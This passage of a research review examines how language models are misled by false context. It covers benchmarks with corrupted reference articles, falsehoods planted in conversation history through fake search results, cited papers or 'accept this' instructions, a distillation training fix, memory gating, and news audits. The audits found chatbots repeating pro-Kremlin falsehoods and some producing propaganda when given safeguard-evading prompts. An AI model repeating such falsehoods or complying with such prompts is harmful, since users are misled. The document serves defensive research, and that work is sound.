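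*QMFOL* (2026) tested models on logic problems with up to 20 distracting rules. Adding all 20 lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 96.4% for GPT-5.4 and from 99.7% to 98.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy fell more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 85.9% to 76.6%. *GraphNIAH* (2026) hid the relevant facts in very long inputs and found that the type of filler text had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

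### False text and models released in 2026

False documents are still a serious problem. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) started with multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. A language model turned each question and its answer into a short reference article, then wrote 12 corrupted versions. Some stated a wrong answer, while others kept the right answer but contained a numerical error or a lot of filler. Each tested model answered 700 questions, usually with five articles from a single category.

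| Articles supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Correct | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| With filler | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| With a plausible wrong answer | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Mixture of all versions | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was misled far less than the other models by articles containing plausible wrong answers, but it still scored slightly lower with those articles than with none. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly from memory, yet its accuracy fell to 29.9% with the misleading articles, evidently because it dropped correct answers when an article contradicted them.

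Llama 3.1 scored 42.3% with no articles and 94.0% with filler, so the articles with filler must still have revealed many of the answers. These results show that filler rarely distracts a model from a correct statement, but they don't show that the model can cope when the search finds nothing useful.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one Claude model wrote all the corrupted articles, which may have affected how other Claude models responded to them. Their experiment also doesn't show why Opus 4.6 did so well. The cause may be the model's size, its general training, or specific training on unreliable documents.

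Increasing a model's size alone doesn't seem to make it better at resisting false information. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models false statements about questions the models had already answered correctly without help. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 switched to the false answer 63.7% of the time, the 14-billion version 70.9%, and the 32-billion version 85.4%. The comparison is not exact, because each version was tested only on the questions it had answered correctly, and these differed between versions.

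Supplying a true statement as well as the false one reduced the average rate at which the six models chose the false answer from 75.4% to 21.0%. The rate was 38.1% when the false statement came first and 3.9% when it came second. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) found a similar weakness in frontier models that search for information themselves. One plausible false page at the top of the search results greatly reduced their accuracy, even though they could also reach correct pages.

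Even factual pages can mislead search agents. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted factual documents that answered a slightly different question from the user's. The agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by as much as 17.3.

Wang and colleagues told models to use only applicable information and to abstain when it was missing or contradictory. When the only statement supplied was true but about the wrong year, place or person, the instruction roughly halved the rate of misled answers, from 29.3% to 15.1%. But correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models abstained on most questions they could have answered from memory. An instruction is therefore a poor substitute for training if users still expect answers.

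The newest models are largely untested. Wang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help check their questions but did not test either model on them, and no published study appears to have tested either model on planted false passages. Nobody appears to have trained a model released in 2026 on corrupted knowledge and compared it with a copy without that training. That experiment would show whether current models still need this training, but outside researchers could run it only on models whose developers release the weights or offer fine-tuning.

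## What happens once a falsehood has entered the conversation?

In dialogue, one false reply can make another more likely, because it becomes part of the dialogue history, which the system uses to search for passages, score them and write its next reply. A wrong answer from a question-answering system usually doesn't affect later answers, because each question is handled separately.

### How one false reply leads to the next

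In the invented husky example, the selector scored each sentence for closeness to the history, giving the true one 2.0, the false one 1.8 and the irrelevant one 0. Suppose the system then tells the user that companies like Starbucks use huskies to deliver hot drinks, and the user asks what else huskies do. The history now mentions Starbucks and deliveries, so the false sentence resembles it more closely. The table shows how that sentence's weight changes if its history score rises from 1.8 to 2.8 and every other number stays the same.

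| Weight of the false sentence | Before the false reply | After the false reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| After posterior reweighting, if g is correct | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| After posterior reweighting, if g repeats the claim | 0.51 | 0.61 |

With a correct generated sentence g, the true sentence still has the highest weight, 0.50, but the false sentence would overtake it if its score rose by about 1.4 points instead of one. A correct g is also less likely now, because the model that writes g reads the same history. The falsehood can also skew the search results if the search uses recent turns as its query.

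The usual scores on Wizard of Wikipedia can't show this loop, because people wrote the history in each test example. The system never has to continue a conversation that contains its own mistake.

### Planting a false claim in an earlier reply

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues edited conversations to see whether models would accept a false claim and keep repeating it (*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, 2026). They tested small, inexpensive versions of three model families on ten facts, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and George Washington being the first US president. In each 15-turn conversation, the model answered four ordinary questions about the fact, was shown the falsehood by turn 5, and then answered ten more questions.

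The researchers kept the falsehood the same and varied its apparent source. In one version, they replaced the model's fourth reply with a false statement and then asked about its consequences. In the others, the false claim appeared in the turn-5 message as an argument, a paper the user cited, a block of text made to look like a verified search result, or an instruction to treat the claim as true. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether each reply affirmed the falsehood. A human expert checked 120 of these judgments and changed none of the yes-or-no verdicts.

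The table gives the percentage of replies from turn 5 onwards that affirmed the falsehood, with 1,100 replies behind each figure.

| Apparent source of the falsehood | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier reply | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| An argument in the user's message | 0.0 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| A paper the user cites | 0.0 | 23.5 | 8.0 |
| A fake search result | 0.0 | 68.2 | 15.8 |
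| An instruction to accept it | 0.0 | 94.0 | 84.2 |

The models almost never accepted a falsehood just because it appeared in one of their own replies. This is reassuring, but the test was easy. The models reliably get these facts right, and their earlier correct answers were still in the conversation. The turn-5 question also pointed out the contradiction by telling the model that it had said 1 + 1 was 1, not 2. It wrongly placed the claim in the model's "very first response", when the researchers had put it in the fourth. Normally, nobody would point out a false reply about huskies, a subject on which the model is less reliable.

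The fake search result is closer to what a knowledge-grounded system faces, and here the models differed widely. Gemini affirmed the falsehood in 68.2% of replies when it seemed to come from a search, but in 23.5% when the user cited the same kind of evidence. Some of that gap may come from the format, because the fake result was labeled as a system injection. The 23.5% is also uncertain, because Gemini never accepted the cited paper when Giovanny and colleagues repeated the test on two of the facts with more random word choice.

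The planted text may have affected GPT-5.4 Mini even though all its answers were correct. The researchers couldn't see that model's token probabilities, so they examined the larger GPT-5.4, using a much shorter conversation and asking for the answer alone. With the false sum in the history, the probability of "2" fell from almost 1 to about 0.44, and the model answered "1". It still answered correctly for the other four facts they examined.

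### Whether the falsehood fades

Models that accepted a falsehood usually did so at once. In 86% of the affected Gemini conversations and 92% of the affected GLM ones, the first false reply came at turn 5. What followed was unstable:

| Conversations | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed the falsehood at least once | 264 of 500 | 182 of 500 |
| Later gave at least one reply without it | 195 | 172 |
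| Then affirmed it again | 166 | 140 |

Gemini dropped the falsehood and avoided it until the end in only 29 of its 264 affected conversations (11%), and GLM did so in 32 of 182 (18%). One correct reply is therefore weak evidence that a conversation has recovered. The problem may be less severe in ordinary dialogue, because 100 of each model's affected conversations contained the instruction to accept the falsehood, which stayed in the history for the model to follow.

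In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three copies of a model a false passage, then had the three debate a question for up to five turns. The misinformed copy stated the wrong answer that the passage was meant to produce in its first turn in 30% to 64% of debates, depending on the model and the type of question. A copy that disagreed with the misinformed copy was no more likely to switch to its answer than to the answer of any other copy it disagreed with. Over several turns, the groups tended to converge rather than drift towards the wrong answer.

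The group adopted the misinformed copy's answer far more often when that copy spoke last in each turn (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). The copies that had read the false passage also seldom corrected a wrong answer. In debates with five copies, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed copies that began with a wrong answer had switched to the correct one by their last turn.

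In these groups, the copies that had not read the false passage could outnumber the one that had. An ordinary chat lacks most of this protection. Only the user can contradict the chatbot, and the user may be asking because they don't know the answer.

Giovanny and colleagues also tested a defence against tampering. After each turn, the software stores a hash, a short code calculated from the whole conversation. Before the next turn, it recalculates the code and restores the last clean copy if the two differ. This caught all 20 conversations with a rewritten reply, but that result was guaranteed because the same software did the rewriting and the checking. It caught none of the conversations with a fake search result, because nobody had altered the earlier turns. It would also miss the husky reply, because the system wrote that reply itself and nobody altered it afterwards.

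### Training a model to disregard its early guesses

A model's own earlier answers can also mislead it, without any tampering. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which the user reveals a problem bit by bit. In one example, the user first asks how many laps Ben has finished, then says that he planned to swim 30 laps a day for 10 days, and finally adds that he strained his leg after 3 days and had to stop. A model that guesses 300 after the second message already has a wrong answer in its history when the last message provides the information needed to reach the correct answer, 90.

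Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of problems when it received them whole, but 65.9% when the information came in pieces. Replacing its early replies with neutral phrases such as "Message received" raised the second figure to 80.6%. The model's guesses in those replies therefore seem to account for more than half of the drop.

The training method, canonical-context distillation, uses two copies of the model. The student reads the piecemeal conversation h, with its early guesses left in, and writes a final answer y of T tokens. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the complete problem c. It writes nothing itself, but calculates how probable each possible next token would be at every point in the student's answer. Training reduces the average KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

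loss = (1/T) Σₜ KL( student's probabilities given h and y so far ‖ teacher's probabilities given c and y so far )

Suppose that when the student reaches the number of laps, it gives 300 a probability of 0.7 and 90 a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at that point is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) = 1.03. If the student shifts to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04, so reducing the divergence teaches the student to answer as if the early guess weren't there.

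Lin and colleagues took problems from a collection of school mathematics questions and an expanded version of it, and split each problem into pieces. They had Qwen3-8B play both the user, who revealed one piece at a time, and the assistant. They kept about 6,000 conversations in which the user had revealed every piece, and removed the final answer from each. Nobody planted wrong answers, so any errors in the history were ones the model had made itself while it lacked information. These errors are a more natural kind of noise than randomly chosen sentences.

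Training raised accuracy on mathematics problems given piece by piece from 65.9% to 82.5%. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on problems from the same source reached 74.8%, and supervised fine-tuning on the same conversations left the score unchanged. The average score on five other kinds of task, including writing code and summarising documents, rose from 36.9 to 49.8, although the model had trained only on mathematics.

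The researchers then gave the model 103 complete problems and planted a false answer alongside each, usually the correct number plus one. In one version, the assistant gave the false answer in an earlier reply and claimed to have solved the problem and checked the result. In the other, the user offered it as a verified hint.

| Problem supplied | Correct before training | Correct after training |
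|---|---|---|
| Complete, with nothing added | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Wrong answer in an earlier assistant reply | 33.0% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answer in the user's message | 63.1% | 88.3% |

The untrained model's fall to 33.0% seems to conflict with the results of Giovanny and colleagues, whose models almost never accepted a false claim from their own earlier replies. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model can recall who was the first US president, but it has to work out the answer to a mathematics problem. Lin and colleagues turned off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning mode and asked only for the final answer, which made it easy for the model to repeat the number already in the conversation.

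A model could pass this test by ignoring all its earlier replies, which would make it poor at conversation. To check for this, the researchers had the trained model generate a random number early in the conversation and add it to the final answer. Its accuracy was again 82.5%, so it could still use its earlier replies when the task required them.

Misinformation is a harder problem than a bad guess. In these tests, the user's messages contained everything needed to find the right answer, so the model could safely give them priority over its own replies. But a chat about huskies may contain nothing to show that the Starbucks story is false. If the false passage is still among the retrieved text, a model that ignores its earlier reply will read the story again. The teacher must also be more accurate than the student, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct the teacher's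 errors.

A developer could adapt the method by giving the teacher a true passage and a clean history, and the student a history containing a false reply. This would be noise-injected training with the noise in the conversation instead of the knowledge. It would need false replies matched with true passages, which conversation datasets don't provide.

### Keeping mistakes out of long-term memory

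Some assistants save facts about the user for later conversations, so a mistake can outlive the chat in which it arose. *AgentMemGate* (Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari, 2026) studies one common mistake, storing a plan as a fact. For example, a user says they might move to Seattle, the assistant records Seattle as their home, and weeks later it looks for a restaurant in the wrong city.

Their system checks each statement before it enters the user's profile:

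1. A language model extracts possible facts from the user's message.
2. It matches each one to a field in the profile, such as home city or employer, and drops any that don't fit.
3. A classifier labels the statement as speculation, a completed event, a correction or something else.
4. Speculation waits outside the profile, where the assistant can't use it. Everything else goes in immediately.
5. Later messages either confirm the plan, which moves it into the profile, or show that the user has abandoned it, which deletes it.

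The main test had 60 conversations, 40 of them with plans that the user abandoned or left open. An assistant that recorded statements literally stored 35 of those 40 plans as current facts before their outcome was known. With the gate, it stored none, and its accuracy on questions about the user rose from 65% to 95%. In a separate, harder set of 147 conversations, the gate reduced the share of such plans that the profile still listed as facts at the end from 23.9% to 3.4%, and accuracy rose from 53.7% to 66.7%. Two existing memory products, Mem0 and Graphiti, presented 35.2% and 27.3% of the plans in this set as facts at some point before their outcome was known. Language models wrote all these conversations, so the figures don't measure how often the mistake happens to real users.

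Asking the extractor to record plans as plans worked nearly as well as the gate in the main test, where it recorded only one of the 40 plans as a fact without the gate. The instruction worked less well when users sounded more certain, for instance by giving a date for the move.

The gate can also hold back something true. When a user confirmed a plan only by mentioning it in passing, the literal assistant answered 13 of 20 questions correctly with the gate and 19 of 20 without it. The assistant without the gate had stored the plan too early, and in these conversations the plan happened to come true.

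The gate checks only whether the user has described something that has already happened, not whether the statement is true, so it would not stop ordinary misinformation. It would let a confident false statement into any profile that had a suitable field. Sharma and colleagues mention another system, ConsistencyGate, that stores a fact only if the answers to repeated queries agree that the evidence supports it. This is closer to fact-checking, but one model may repeat the same myth in every answer.

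It could still be useful to hold a doubtful claim about the world until something confirms it. A dialogue system could keep the Starbucks story out of its memory until an independent source supported it. To stop the selector from favouring passages that agree with the story, the system would also have to keep it out of the conversation history or mark it there as unconfirmed.

### How often public chatbots repeat false claims

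In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten well-known chatbots on ten false claims from the news. It used three prompts for each claim, according to Mediafax's *Cele mai populare 10 chatbot-uri cu inteligență artificială furnizează utilizatorilor informații false*, a Romanian news report. One was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one was designed to get round the chatbot's safeguards.

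Leading AI chatbots repeated a false claim in 35% of cases, up from 18% a year earlier, according to *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше* from the Ukrainian site Mezha.Media. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* links the rise to web search. Once the chatbots could search, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

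The share of prompts that got a false answer nearly doubled, from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, partly because the chatbots answered more prompts. In 2024 they answered 69% of the prompts, and 26% of those answers were false. In 2025 they answered every prompt, and 35% of the answers were false. If all the remaining answers rejected the false claim, the share of prompts that got a correct rebuttal also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

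A search can supply the falsehood. For example, the audit tested the ten chatbots on the claim that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a fake report that imitated a Romanian news channel and used AI-generated audio of his voice. Six of the chatbots repeated it as fact, and several cited the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. When a claim is newly invented, a search may find few true pages about it, and a model's memory contains nothing about it.

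The results for individual chatbots ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, but each rests on only 30 prompts. ChatGPT's 40% is 12 out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 58%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the prompts covered only ten claims. A third of the prompts were written as if by a bad actor, and a chatbot that complies by writing propaganda has failed in a different way from one misled by a source. Because NewsGuard picks claims that are already circulating as falsehoods, the 35% rate is weak evidence of how chatbots handle everyday questions.

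A more recent test gave better results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), the American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). NPR then compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks.

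On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, though they still challenged it in most cases. Some questions contained the falsehood, which put it in the dialogue history before the system responded. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

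The two audits used different claims, prompts and sets of products, so their results can't be read as a rise from 65% to 75% in a year. NPR also counted an answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all, so not every failure repeated the falsehood. Both audits scored answers to set questions, and neither reports what happened when a user carried on the conversation after a false answer.

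The audits also can't show whether a training method works, because they test whole products. A chatbot's answer depends on its search engine, any blocked or preferred sites, hidden instructions, and the model, and a company can change any of these without announcing it. The Decoder reports that in March 2025 Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network directly, but then began using the network's posts on the Russian social media site VK. A new list of blocked sites could cause a change like that without any retraining. To credit noise-injected training, or blame the lack of it, an auditor would need to compare two versions of the same product that differed only in how the developer had trained the model.
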